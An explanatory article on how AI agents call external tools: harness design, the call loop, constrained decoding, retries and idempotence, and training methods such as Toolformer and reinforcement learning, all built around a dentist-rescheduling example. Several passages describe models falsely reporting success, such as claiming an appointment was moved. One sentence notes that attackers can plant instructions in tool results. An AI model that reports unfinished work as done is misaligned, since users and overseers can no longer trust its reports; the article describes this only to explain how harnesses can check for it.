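# How AI systems use external tools, and what separates general from narrow systems

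## What a language model does and what has to be added before it can act

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and similar products have such a model at their core. On its own the model produces only text. The products can also search the web, run code, edit files and operate other software because engineers have built ordinary programs around the model that turn some of its text into actions. The request "Move my Thursday dentist appointment to next week and tell my sister" shows which work the model does and which work the other programs do.

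A model alone can draft a note to the dental practice, a text message for the sister and a list of steps for the user to follow. It cannot look up the appointment time, because the calendar is not in its input, and it cannot change the calendar entry or send the message. It can still write "Done, I've moved it and let her know", and the user cannot tell from that sentence whether anything has happened.

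### Continuing a text, one token at a time

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens x₁ to xₙ, it computes the probability P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 runs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a language model as "a machine for continuing text". Some models write out reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before the reply, but they generate it by the same procedure.

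A model trained only to predict text will continue a prompt, but the continuation may not be an answer. After training only on web pages, it might follow the dentist request with a second request, because web pages contain lists of such sentences. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses. They also format the input so that a reply is the natural continuation. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a blog tutorial, shows the raw text that Google's Gemma model receives. The user's sentence sits between markers that show whose turn it is, and the text ends just after a marker that opens the model's turn.

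In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, a person or a program scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make the kind of output found in high-scoring attempts more probable. For the dentist request, a scoring program could check whether the appointment is now in next week's calendar and whether the sister's inbox contains a message. In the alternative, supervised training, the model learns to imitate recorded examples. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed examples often teach too little about exploring and recovering from errors, and that researchers have therefore moved towards reinforcement learning for tasks with many steps.

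Training does not give the model facts particular to a request, such as last week's booking, so these have to be in the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. The window has a maximum size, and filling it has drawbacks even below that maximum. Anthropic's post *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that the usual architecture relates every token to every other, which gives n² pairs for n tokens, and that models recall details less accurately as the window fills.

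The model also keeps nothing from one request to the next. The tutorial's first chatbot sends each line the user types to the model separately. When the author types that his shirt is blue and then asks what colour it is, the model replies that it has no way of knowing. A few lines of code fix this by keeping a list of everything both sides have written and sending the whole list every time. The conversation is still a series of separate calls, each with a longer transcript attached.

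### The program around the model

The program that resends the transcript is the start of a harness. To let the model act, the harness must also put descriptions of the available tools in the context, check the model's output for a structured request to use one, run the corresponding function, add the result to the context and call the model again. Educated Guesswork does all this in under 350 lines of code.

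The tutorial also shows how completely the model depends on what the harness returns. It gave a small model two functions, one to read a room's temperature and one to turn on the heating. The first had no thermometer and always returned 25. The second only returned the sentence "The heat is now on", after which the model wrote that it had turned on the heat. When that function returned an empty string instead, the model wrote that it had no access to external tools, immediately after using two of them. The tutorial warns that results vary from run to run and that a stronger model would probably do better. But if a messaging service fails and the harness still reports "sent", even a stronger model has no independent way to detect that the sister never got the message.

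Engineers have not settled how much the word "harness" covers. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding systems, uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", which became popular early in 2026, and counts everything except the model as harness. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* defines a harness by its aim, which is to give the model the context it needs at every step and nothing misleading. Some writers reserve "scaffold" for what a developer assembles beforehand, such as instructions and tool descriptions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that running systems keep rebuilding this material, so the two terms overlap in practice.

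The strictest proposal comes from Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, who sets four conditions:

- a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result;
- an interface through which it can alter something outside itself;
- active selection of what enters and leaves the context;
- at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates, such as a cap on the number of tool calls.

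The last condition is contentious. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns all reasoning to the model and holds that the harness "does not second-guess model outputs". Macedo wants ordinary code to check the real state of things, because a model that hits an obstacle may falsely report success. The "Done" in the dentist example is such a report, and a harness that reread the calendar before passing on the reply would catch it. This check tests the model's claim about the world without interfering with its reasoning, so a designer could accept most of both positions.

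### Tools, workflows and agents

A tool is a function or service outside the model that the harness can run when the model's output calls for it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates tools that fetch information from tools that change something, and adds a third type, agents that serve as tools for other agents. Reading the calendar fetches information. Moving the appointment and texting the sister change things, and a mistake in either does more harm.

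OpenAI and Anthropic use "workflow" in different senses. For OpenAI, it is any sequence of steps that leads to the user's goal, so an agent is something that carries out workflows. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses it for a system in which a programmer sets the order of model calls and tool calls in advance, and contrasts this with an agent, in which the model directs the process. Anthropic's sense is more useful because it distinguishes systems by whether the programmer or the model decides what happens next.

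The word "agent" has no single agreed definition. In *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 comment on the Anthropic post of the same name, Willison complained that most people who use the word seem to assume everyone shares their definition. OpenAI defines agents by the work people delegate to them. Its *New tools for building agents* (2025) calls them "systems that independently accomplish tasks on behalf of users", and its practical guide adds that the model must manage the execution, choose tools as the situation requires, recognise when the work is complete and hand control back if it fails. Anthropic defines agents by how they work. It first described models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", and by September 2025 had shortened this to "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). OpenAI's criterion matters to a person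 who hands over the dentist request, because they want the job done without supervision, while an engineer can check Anthropic's by reading the code.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey from Duke University, treat the matter as one of degree. They measure "agenticness" along five dimensions taken from earlier work:

- environmental interaction, or how far the system perceives, understands and changes its surroundings;
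- learning and adaptation, or whether it improves and adjusts its behaviour;
- autonomy, or how far it operates without outside guidance;
- goal-directed behaviour, or how well it forms, understands and achieves objectives;
- temporal coherence, or whether memory, context and intent stay consistent over time.

Neither company's one-sentence definition mentions learning or consistency over time. The dimensions are also at least partly independent. Lassiter and Bent report an argument by Feng and colleagues that a designer can set a system's autonomy separately from its capability. A harness that asks the user to approve the text to the sister makes the system less autonomous without making the model less capable. A scale doesn't provide a cut-off, and for many purposes people want a yes or a no. A workable cut-off, close to Anthropic's definition, is that an agent is a system in which a model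 pursues a task by repeatedly choosing its next action based on the results of earlier ones.

### Three systems to try the definitions on

A chatbot whose only tool is search can be a workflow or an agent. If the program runs a search on every message and pastes the results into the context, the programmer has fixed the order of steps and the system is a workflow. If the model decides whether to search, reads the results and can search again in different words, it is using a tool in a loop and barely counts as an agent. OpenAI probably wouldn't call it one, since its guide excludes simple chatbots and expects an agent's tools to take actions as well as gather context. Macedo's test also excludes it, because a search changes nothing. The test seems too strict, since it would also exclude a system that spent an hour following leads through two hundred web pages. The five dimensions describe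 the chatbot better, as a system with very little environmental interaction. For the dentist request, it could find the practice's telephone number and opening hours.

A fixed script that calls a model twice is easier to classify. In the first call the model might extract the new date from the dentist's email, and in the second it might write a message to the sister, which the script then sends. Anthropic calls this pattern prompt chaining and classes it as a workflow. OpenAI's guide does not count it as an agent because the model does not control the execution, and it fails Macedo's first condition because it has no loop that responds to results. The script does act on the world, since the sister gets her message, so having effects is not what makes something an agent. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) instead defines an agent as one or more model calls wrapped with external interaction,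 and treats even a single call without any action as a degenerate case. That definition is convenient for designing a programming notation, but it does not distinguish the script from a system that chooses its own steps.

The distinction between workflows and agents is clear at the extremes, but between them it is a matter of how much the programmer leaves for the model to decide. Anthropic's list of workflows includes routing, in which a model classifies the input to select the branch that runs next, and a pattern in which a central model breaks the task into subtasks that nobody specified beforehand. In both, the model decides part of the path.

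The third system is a coding agent that runs for hours, and it meets every definition. The model reads files, edits them, runs the tests and uses the failures to choose its next edit. The harness usually also enforces a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds. Macedo applies the four conditions to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and both meet them.

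A model without memory can keep at one job for an afternoon largely because of the harness. When the transcript nears the limit of the context window, Claude Code has the model summarise it, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs, and then starts a fresh window with the summary and the five most recently opened files. Agents also write notes to a file and read them back later. A main agent can also pass a piece of work to a second agent with an empty window, which may use tens of thousands of tokens and often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. Anthropic describes all three techniques and acknowledges that summarising the transcript can drop a detail whose importance only appears later. Temporal coherence, in Lassiter and Bent's terms, is therefore a property of the model and harness together. So is much of the learning, because the network in this kind of system stays the same during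 the job while the notes change.

### What the appointment leaves open

With a calendar tool and a messaging tool, the same coding agent could probably handle the dentist appointment. It would look up Thursday, try the practice's booking page, find Monday full, book Tuesday and write to the sister. Each step depends on predicted text that a program has to recognise, check and carry out, and it can fail at any of those points. This section first explains how text becomes action and how a model learns which tool to ask for.

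Adding the two tools would take little work. Educated Guesswork attributes this to training that teaches models to use tools in general rather than any particular tool, so a new capability needs only a new function and a description of it. The added tools might make the agent more general, or it might still be a coding agent with two extra functions. Deciding which requires a definition of what makes a system general.

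The request also leaves out details such as the booking page, what to do if next week is full, and why the sister needs to know (perhaps she was going to drive). The system has to turn one sentence into an ordered series of steps and keep the purpose in view when a step fails. It does much of this work by writing out plans and reasoning. Experiments are needed to find out what language contributes to planning and pursuing a goal, and whether the written plan guides the actions or merely accompanies them.

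## How a tool call works, step by step

Every tool call passes through the harness. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Suppose the dentist request arrives on Wednesday 7 October 2026 and the harness has five tools. `find_appointments` reads the user's calendar, `find_contact` looks up a person, `find_free_slots` requests openings from the dental practice, `move_appointment` changes a booking, and `send_message` sends a text.

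### Describing the tools to the model

The model never receives the code behind these functions. It receives a tool description for each one, usually in JSON, a notation that pairs names with values. The description of `move_appointment` could be:

```json
{
  "name": "move_appointment",
  "description": "Move a booked appointment to a new time. Updates the practice's booking and the user's calendar.",
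  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "appointment_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The id returned by find_appointments"
      },
      "new_start": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Local time, as YYYY-MM-DDTHH:MM"
      }
    },
    "required": ["appointment_id", "new_start"]
  }
}
```

The harness or the model provider's server rewrites the tool descriptions in a notation that the model saw in training and places them near the start of the context. OpenAI's *Function calling* notes that the descriptions therefore take up room in the context window and that customers pay for them as input. As a rough rule, the guide suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

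The wording matters a good deal. The model can tell which function to use first because the first field mentions `find_appointments`. OpenAI suggests an "intern test", which checks whether a person could use the function correctly given only its description. It also advises developers to leave out any argument whose value their program already has. The harness already has the user's identity, so `move_appointment` has no user field for the model to fill in wrongly. The harness should also put today's date in the context, because "next week" has no definite meaning without it.

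### How the harness recognises a call

Once the model has the appointment's id and a list of free times, its output can contain this call:

```json
{
  "id": "call_4",
  "name": "move_appointment",
  "arguments": {
    "appointment_id": "apt_208",
    "new_start": "2026-10-13T15:00"
  }
}
```

The harness has to distinguish this from a sentence that merely mentions moving an appointment. One way is to give the model special tokens, which are vocabulary entries that stand for structure instead of words. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models on such a format, called harmony. One special token opens a message and another separates the message's header from its content. For the call above, the header would contain `to=functions.move_appointment`, followed by a special token marking the content as JSON, and then the arguments. Token number 200012 would end the message and signal a tool call.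 A finished answer ends with token 200002 instead, so the serving program can determine from the last token alone whether there is a tool call to run. Harmony also sorts output into channels, with one for the chain of thought, another for the answer to the user, and a third for most function calls.

Most developers never handle these tokens, because the provider's interface turns them into reserved message fields. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents one such interface. A response that requests a tool has the stop reason `tool_use` and a block with an id, the tool's name and the arguments. The harness replies with a result block that carries the same id. Educated Guesswork shows the text that models receive behind such an interface. The same JSON tool description became a bracketed list for a model from the French company Mistral, and something close to programming-language function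 definitions for gpt-oss.

### The loop

A harness for the dentist request could run on this pseudocode:

```text
context = instructions + today's date + tool descriptions + request

repeat up to 20 times:
    output = run the model on context
    add output to context

    if output contains no tool call:
        show output to the user
        stop

    for each call in output:
        if the tool does not exist or the arguments are invalid:
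            result = an error message
        else if the call needs approval and the user refuses:
            result = "The user declined this call"
        else:
            result = run the tool with the arguments
        add result to context, labelled with the call's id

tell the user that the task is unfinished
```

Besides the format, a careful harness would confirm that `apt_208` is an id that `find_appointments` returned and that 15:00 on 13 October was among the free times. Approval belongs at the same point, after the model has written the call and before the harness runs it. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* describes library code that runs the whole loop automatically, but tells developers to write the loop themselves if a person has to approve calls. Models can also write programs that make several calls at once, but OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends direct calls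 for work that needs approval.

The full request takes five runs of the model:

| Run | Tool calls in the output | What the harness does | Result it adds to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_appointments` for 8 October; `find_contact` for "sister" | Runs both | Dentist at 15:00, `apt_208`; Maya and her number |
| 2 | `find_free_slots` for 12 to 16 October | Runs it | Tuesday 13 October at 15:00; Thursday 15 October at 09:30 |
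| 3 | `move_appointment` for `apt_208` to Tuesday at 15:00 | Checks the arguments, asks the user, then runs it | Moved, with the new time |
| 4 | `send_message` to Maya | Shows the user the draft, then sends it | Accepted for delivery |
| 5 | None | Shows the reply and stops | None |

The result of the third run could be:

```json
{
  "call_id": "call_4",
  "status": "moved",
  "appointment_id": "apt_208",
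  "new_start": "2026-10-13T15:00"
}
```

OpenAI lets developers choose the format of a tool's result. It can be JSON, a plain sentence or an error code, because the model processes it as more text. This flexibility creates a security risk, since an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or email that the tool returns.

The pseudocode stops when the output contains no call, which is slightly too simple. Anthropic lists several other reasons why a model's output can end, such as a length limit or a refusal, and neither means that the task of moving the appointment is done. Some tools also run on the provider's servers. For web search, Anthropic runs a similar loop internally and returns the finished answer. That loop also has a cap, and if the model reaches it, the developer's program receives a paused response and has to send it back for the work to continue.

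### Removing tokens that would break the format

A model can leave out a bracket or write "Tuesday" where the function needs a date. The harness can reject such a call, but constrained decoding prevents the model from writing it. *Function calling* refers to this option as strict mode and recommends that developers always turn it on.

The technique works between the model's prediction and the choice of the next token. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) sets out the general algorithm. A checking program holds the rules of the format, or grammar. At each step it goes through the vocabulary, tests whether each token would be a valid continuation of the text so far, and gives the token a mask value m(t) of 1 if it would and 0 if it would not. The serving program sets the probability of every barred token to zero and picks from the rest. If P(t) is the model's original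 probability for token t, the new probability is

P′(t) = m(t) P(t) / Σᵤ m(u) P(u)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the model has reached the value of `new_start`. To keep the arithmetic short, treat each possible value as a single token, ignore the time of day, and use these invented probabilities:

| Next token | Original probability | Allowed by the grammar? | New probability |
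|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| 2026-10-13 | 0.24 | Yes | 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60 |
| 2026-10-20 | 0.16 | Yes | 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.40 |
| next week | 0.10 | No | 0 |

The grammar constraint lowers the chance of a malformed value from 0.60 to zero and raises the chance of the right date from 0.24 to 0.60, but it also raises the chance of a well-formed date in the wrong week from 0.16 to 0.40. The odds between the two valid dates stay at three to two because the grammar contains nothing about which week the user meant. Without the constraint, the harness would have caught "Tuesday" and asked for a correction, but now some of those errors become bookings on the wrong date, 20 October.

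An agent also needs to write ordinary prose, so the grammar cannot apply to everything. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a decoding program that leaves the text unconstrained until the model writes the opening tag of a particular tool. The program then enforces the grammar for that tool's arguments and lifts it when they are complete. Applying one grammar to the whole reply can stop a model from calling tools. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a case in which developers required every reply to match a JSON format, and the grammar barred the tokens that open a tool call. The models returned valid JSON with no indication that they could no longer call tools, and finding the cause required tracing through source code.

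### A well-formed call can still be wrong

Educated Guesswork asked a small model for the current temperature without naming a room. The temperature function required a location, and the model made up "living room", which still produced a valid call. On some other attempts the model asked which room the user meant, which was the better response. A grammar cannot determine which of these the model does, but the format's design can make the better one easier. OpenAI's strict mode requires the model to fill in every field, so developers can allow the value "null" for information that may be missing. Without that option, the model cannot mark an argument as unknown once it has started the call.

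The same weakness shows up in the choice of tool. In one test in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), restricting the output to valid tool names raised a 7-billion-parameter model's correct selections from 49.5% to 78.1%. On another benchmark, the restriction lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's reliability score from 83.6% to 60.9%. According to the paper, this was probably because it pushed the model towards naming a tool even when none was appropriate.

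Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, examined this effect more closely by giving three small models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, 200 requests in English and Korean. Each request came once with ten tools that included a suitable one, and once with ten that did not. The grammar allowed the ten tool names and the word "None", so the models could always decline. For the smallest model in English, adding the grammar to one-line answers raised correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0% but lowered correct refusals from 59.0% to 35.5%. Compared with answers of unrestricted length, correct refusals fell clearly in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and rose clearly in none.

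Under the grammar, 698 refusals did go from wrong to right. In 545 of these, the model's earlier output had contained no readable answer, so Lee describes the gain as repair rather than better judgment. Commercial models are far larger than these, so the size of the loss may be different for them. But the same arithmetic applies. When most of a model's probability is on forbidden continuations, the grammar shifts it to the permitted ones, whether or not they fit the request.

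### Reading, computing, changing things and operating a screen

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey, write the running of a tool as

Exec(d, u; s) → (f, s′)

Here d is the tool, u is the arguments, s is the state of the outside world before the call, f is the feedback the model receives, and s′ is the state after the call. This notation makes the main kinds of access easy to distinguish.

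- Reading returns feedback that depends on the outside state and leaves that state as it was. `find_appointments` does this, and so does a web search.
- Computing returns feedback that depends only on the arguments, again without changing anything outside. Lambert, in *Tool Use and Function Calling*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a model that writes a short program for the 50th Fibonacci number and receives 12,586,269,025 from the computer that runs it.
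- Changing outside state makes s′ different from s. `move_appointment` and `send_message` belong here.
- Operating a screen gives the model the controls that a person would use, and through them it can do any of the other three.

For screen control, the harness sends the model a picture of the screen, and the model replies with a call such as a click at a given position or some text to type. The harness performs the action and sends a new picture. Anthropic publishes ready-made descriptions for a desktop tool and a browser tool, and *Handle tool calls* specifies that their results may contain images as well as text. The model does not operate the mouse itself, and Amazon Web Services' *Anthropic Claude tool use* reminds developers that their own program must run each action.

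Clicking on the screen is useful if the dental practice has a booking page but no interface for other programs, but it gives the harness much less to check. The name `move_appointment` shows what the call does, while a click 640 pixels across and 410 down might show next week's calendar or confirm a booking. If changes need approval, the harness has to work out what is under the pointer. Command-line tools pose a milder version of this problem, since the same tool can add two numbers, read a file or delete it, but the harness can at least inspect the command.

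### Several calls, failed calls and repeated calls

In the first run of the trace, the model requested the calendar entry and the sister's number together. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the harness can run them at the same time. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* specifies that calls in one turn have no order and that Claude normally puts dependent calls in separate turns. Occasionally it puts them in the same turn, for example by requesting an update to something alongside the call that creates it. Anthropic advises running every call anyway and returning whatever error results, after which the model reissues the failed call.

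That works for a call that fails when its prerequisite is missing, but a text message goes through regardless. If the harness tries to move the appointment and texts Maya at the same time, and the practice has just given the slot to someone else, Maya receives false information and no error appears. Xu and colleagues similarly distinguish parallel reading, which is relatively safe, from parallel changes, which can interfere with each other or leave a task half done. For the dentist request, the harness should send the message only after the booking has changed.

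The model receives error messages like any other result and can use them to decide what to do next. It can add the missing value after "Error: missing required 'new_start'", or look for another slot after "that slot is no longer available". Anthropic reports that Claude will retry an invalid call two or three times with corrections before it apologises to the user. Vague errors are much less useful, and an error returned after a change has already been made may be harmful.

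Suppose `send_message` hands the text to the phone network, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The feedback f is "timed out", although in the new state s′ Maya already has the message. The model would get the same feedback if the message had never been sent, and if it repeats the call, Maya gets the text twice. A duplicate text is a small nuisance, but the same fault in a payment tool takes the money twice.

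Repeating a call does no harm if the second call leaves everything in the same state as the first. Engineers call this property idempotence. Moving `apt_208` to 15:00 on 13 October is idempotent, but moving an appointment forward by five days is not, because a second call would move it again. Tools that send messages or make payments need other protection. The harness can check the outside state before it allows a retry, or it can attach a unique key to each intended action so that the receiving service ignores duplicates. The call's id can't be used as that key because a retry gets a new id. Xu and colleagues also describe systems, borrowed from database engineering, that delay a change until the related steps have succeeded, or undo it if one fails. An appointment can be moved back if its old slot is still free, but once Maya has read a message, the system can only send a correction.

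### Where the boundary of "tool" lies

A tool must be outside the model and run at the model's request, so a passage that the harness retrieves and inserts before the model has written anything does not come from a tool. Another product may offer the same search engine as a tool, so whether software counts as a tool depends on how the system uses it. In an intermediate case, OpenAI's interface lets a developer force the model to call a particular function, so the model chooses only the arguments. This still counts as a tool call because the harness runs the function on arguments that the model wrote, even though the developer decided to call it.

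A model that does arithmetic inside its own network is not using a tool. For example, it can work out that a 45-minute appointment at 15:00 ends at 15:45 by predicting tokens, without anything outside the network running. This is still true if it writes out intermediate steps in a chain of thought. It can be hard to tell from a transcript whether a tool was used, because a model can write a program and then write plausible "output" beneath it. The output came from a tool only if the harness ran the program and inserted the result.

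Developers sometimes use the tool call format without running a tool. Anthropic recommends using tool descriptions to get answers in separate, fixed fields, such as name, date and time. The model fills in the arguments, and the developer's program just saves them. By the definition above, this is structured output, even though the message is identical to a tool call.

A second language model that the first one calls for help counts as a tool, and so does a fresh run of the same network with its own context, so "outside the model" has to mean outside the run that made the request. The first model exchanges text with the helper just as it would with a search engine, but the harness should not treat the helper like a search engine. The helper's answer is generated text and may contain the same kinds of error as the first model's own. The helper may also have tools. If the first model asks it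 to "sort out the appointment" and the helper can call `send_message`, the permission check has to apply to the helper's calls too, because a user who approves the request for help hasn't seen the message Maya will receive.

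## How models learn when to call a tool and which one

The harness can check a call's format and ask for permission to run it, but the model chooses which call to make. That choice involves four decisions, and the model could get any of them wrong when handling the dentist request.

- Whether to call a tool. The model tells the user that the appointment is at 14:00 without reading the calendar. The opposite mistake is a call that adds nothing, such as a web search for the meaning of "next week".
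- Which tool to call. The model texts the practice with `send_message` to ask for a new time, although `move_appointment` would change the booking directly.
- What arguments to give. The model passes `apt_001`, an id that no tool has returned.
- When to stop. The model moves the appointment and ends its turn without writing to Maya, or it keeps looking for a better slot after finding a suitable one.

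Developers can influence when a model calls a tool and which one it chooses through instructions in the prompt, training on recorded tool calls, and reinforcement learning on the results of whole tasks. Hu and colleagues expect working products to combine all three.

### Instructions and examples in the prompt

A developer can write "Read the calendar before you state a time" into the context, perhaps with a sample exchange in which a model does so. This doesn't change the network, so it works immediately for a new tool. Hu and colleagues list the drawbacks as extra tokens, delay, and unreliable behaviour on tasks with many steps.

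Instructions also give only coarse control over whether the model calls a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports a test on 2,250 single-step tasks of varying difficulty. Under the default prompt, models made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls. Prompts that discouraged tool use reduced calls on the easy tasks, but also on hard tasks where the models needed the tool. The models called tools less often overall but were no better at distinguishing the two kinds of task.

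### Toolformer: keeping the calls that help

Early training methods relied heavily on people. OpenAI collected human demonstrations for WebGPT, a model that browsed the web to answer long questions. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) wanted a model to generate its own training examples from a handful of demonstrations per tool. They started with GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, and gave it a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system.

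The method has three steps. First, the model is given a prompt with a few examples and inserts possible calls into ordinary web text. Next, a program runs every call. Finally, the program keeps only the calls whose results make the text that follows easier to predict.

The measure of "easier" is the loss, which is high when the model gives the actual text a low probability. For a call at position i in the text x, with some extra text z placed in front, the loss is

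L(z) = −Σⱼ wⱼ₋ᵢ log P(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

where the sum starts at j = i. The weights w fall in the ratio 5 : 4 : 3 : 2 : 1 and are then zero, so only the next five tokens count and the nearest counts most. The program compares two quantities:

L⁺ = L(call with its result)

L⁻ = min{ L(no call), L(call without its result) }

It keeps the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold that the researchers set separately for each tool.

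One of their examples is the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", with a calculator call for 400/1400 just before "29%". Suppose that the extra text changes only the probability of the token "29", which has weight 1/3. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the losses from that token are:

| Extra text | Probability of "29" | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
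| None | 0.01 | 1.54 |
| The call without its result | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| The call with its result, 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

L⁻ is the smaller of the first two losses, 1.00, so the difference is 0.96. The program would keep this call at a threshold of 0.5 and discard it at 1.0. If it had compared the result only with making no call, the difference would have been 1.50 and the call would have passed at either threshold. Taking the minimum keeps the program from crediting the tool's answer with help that the question alone provided.

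The filter scores each tool call by how much it helps predict the text that follows. On real web text, the scores mostly match common sense. A question about the length of the Nile scored 2.08, because the next words gave the length. A calculator call that divided 85 by 23, when the text had "85 patients (23%)", scored −0.02. But a search for "Fast train success", inserted into an advertisement, returned a passage about a rock band's single and still scored 0.92, because irrelevant text can sometimes help with prediction.

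Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls in place. Its score on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 7.5 to 40.4. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, scored 14.0. With calls disabled, the trained model scored 14.8, so most of the gain came from the calculator.

The trained model was less good at judging when to call a tool. Under ordinary decoding, it called one on only 8.5% of the questions in one factual test. The researchers therefore made it start a call whenever the token that opens a call was among its ten most likely choices, which raised the rate to 100% and the score from 19.3 to 26.3. On another test, the model under ordinary decoding had called tools mainly where it would have done badly without them, and the looser rule removed that selectivity. The researchers also fixed the stopping point by allowing at most one call per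 input.

Because the method sampled each call independently, the training text had no examples in which one tool's result was used as another's input. Toolformer therefore could not look up an appointment and then move it. The filter also works poorly for tools that change things, because it has to run each call to check whether the result helps predict the text of a web page. Filtering calls that move appointments would mean moving real ones.

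### Training on recorded calls

Later developers collected or generated recordings of whole tasks, including the request, the tool calls, the results and the final answer. According to Lambert, supervised training on such recordings teaches the format and basic tool selection. A further stage can train the model to prefer the better of two recorded attempts, which can improve how it decides whether to call a tool or answer directly.

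In *UniToolCall*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate about 390,000 recorded examples of tool use. In the test, they gave the model 20 tools with each request, including the right ones, close look-alikes and five chosen at random.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool, one call needed | 66.9% | 92.9% |
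| All tools right, several calls needed | 22.7% | 80.7% |
| Right tool and exactly matching arguments, one call needed | 19.8% | 27.1% |
| Every tool right across a whole conversation | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Tool choice improved far more than arguments did. Some argument errors may not be real, because the test compares each call with a reference answer instead of running it. A looser comparison that accepts similar wording raises the trained model's score from 27.1% to 48.6%. The model scored zero on conversations, but under this measure one wrong call anywhere fails the whole conversation. On one multi-turn benchmark, the share of conversations without errors through the second turn rose from 3.3% to 50.0%.

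The recordings limit what a model can learn from them. In the public data, Liang and colleagues found 5.7 examples of independent calls for every example in which a later call depended on an earlier result, as the dentist request requires. *MATCH* (2026) reports, citing earlier research, that imitation transfers poorly to unfamiliar tools and argument formats.

### Rewarding the outcome of a whole task

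*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses a widely used form of reinforcement learning for tool use. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems and let it call a tool as it worked. Each attempt received a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the intermediate steps.

For each problem, the model makes several attempts. The training program gives attempt i the advantage

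Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, with each attempt counted once for every turn it took. A positive advantage makes the attempt's tokens more likely in future and a negative one makes them less likely. Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage, including its reasoning, its calls and its final answer.

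The training program leaves the tokens of tool results out of the loss but keeps them in the context, so the model can still use them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, states the rule as training only on tokens the model chose. Without this masking, a successful search would also train the model to write search results itself. *Search-R1* (2025), which trained models to query a search engine as they reasoned, reports steadier training and better results with masking. A similar system, *ZeroSearch* (2025), averaged 36.07 over seven question-answering benchmarks with masking and 34.53 without it. The difference is modest and comes from a single 3-billion-parameter model.

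### Assigning credit over many calls

A single reward for the whole attempt doesn't show which tool calls were right. If the model finds the right time slot, moves the appointment and then texts the wrong person, the attempt fails and the training program discourages all three calls equally. Over many attempts, this can make the model less likely to use tools in general.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem. Three succeed, each with a tool call in the first turn and an answer in the second. The fourth makes one call in each of five turns, then gives a wrong answer in the sixth. Successful attempts account for 6 of the 12 turns, so μ and σ are both 0.5, and the advantage is +1 for the successes and −1 for the failure. If each call is 20 tokens long, the successes contribute 60 call tokens at +1 and the failure contributes 100 at −1. The total is −40, although three of the four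 attempts used the tool and succeeded.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* proves that, in general, the total is negative exactly when failed attempts contain more call tokens per turn than successful ones. Failed attempts often do, because a model tends to try again after an error. In the experiment with the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on fresh problems rose at first and then fell below that of a comparison model without tools. The model kept using its tool about as often, but a growing share of its calls failed to run.

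The proposed remedy adds just enough to the advantage of call tokens to keep their average from being negative. It also compares attempts at the same problem with and without a tool, favours whichever did better, and continues to train the model on calls from earlier successful attempts. Together, these changes raised average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.61 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 4.61 for a smaller one. Both models are small, so the size of the effect in commercial systems is unknown.

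Long tasks make the problem worse. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) describes training a computer-use agent with one success-or-failure signal for up to 50 steps. This gave the model too little information, and it could learn nothing about calls it never tried.

Some researchers therefore reward intermediate steps. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), a call with the right name and wrong arguments earns about a third of the credit, and a well-formed call that fails when run earns about two thirds. To teach the model when to stop, the reward falls by

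α × max(0, n − B) / B

where n is the number of calls, B is the number allowed without penalty and α sets the strength of the penalty. A task that needs four calls has B = 6, which leaves room for some exploration. When no tool is needed, the model gets full reward for making no call and nothing otherwise.

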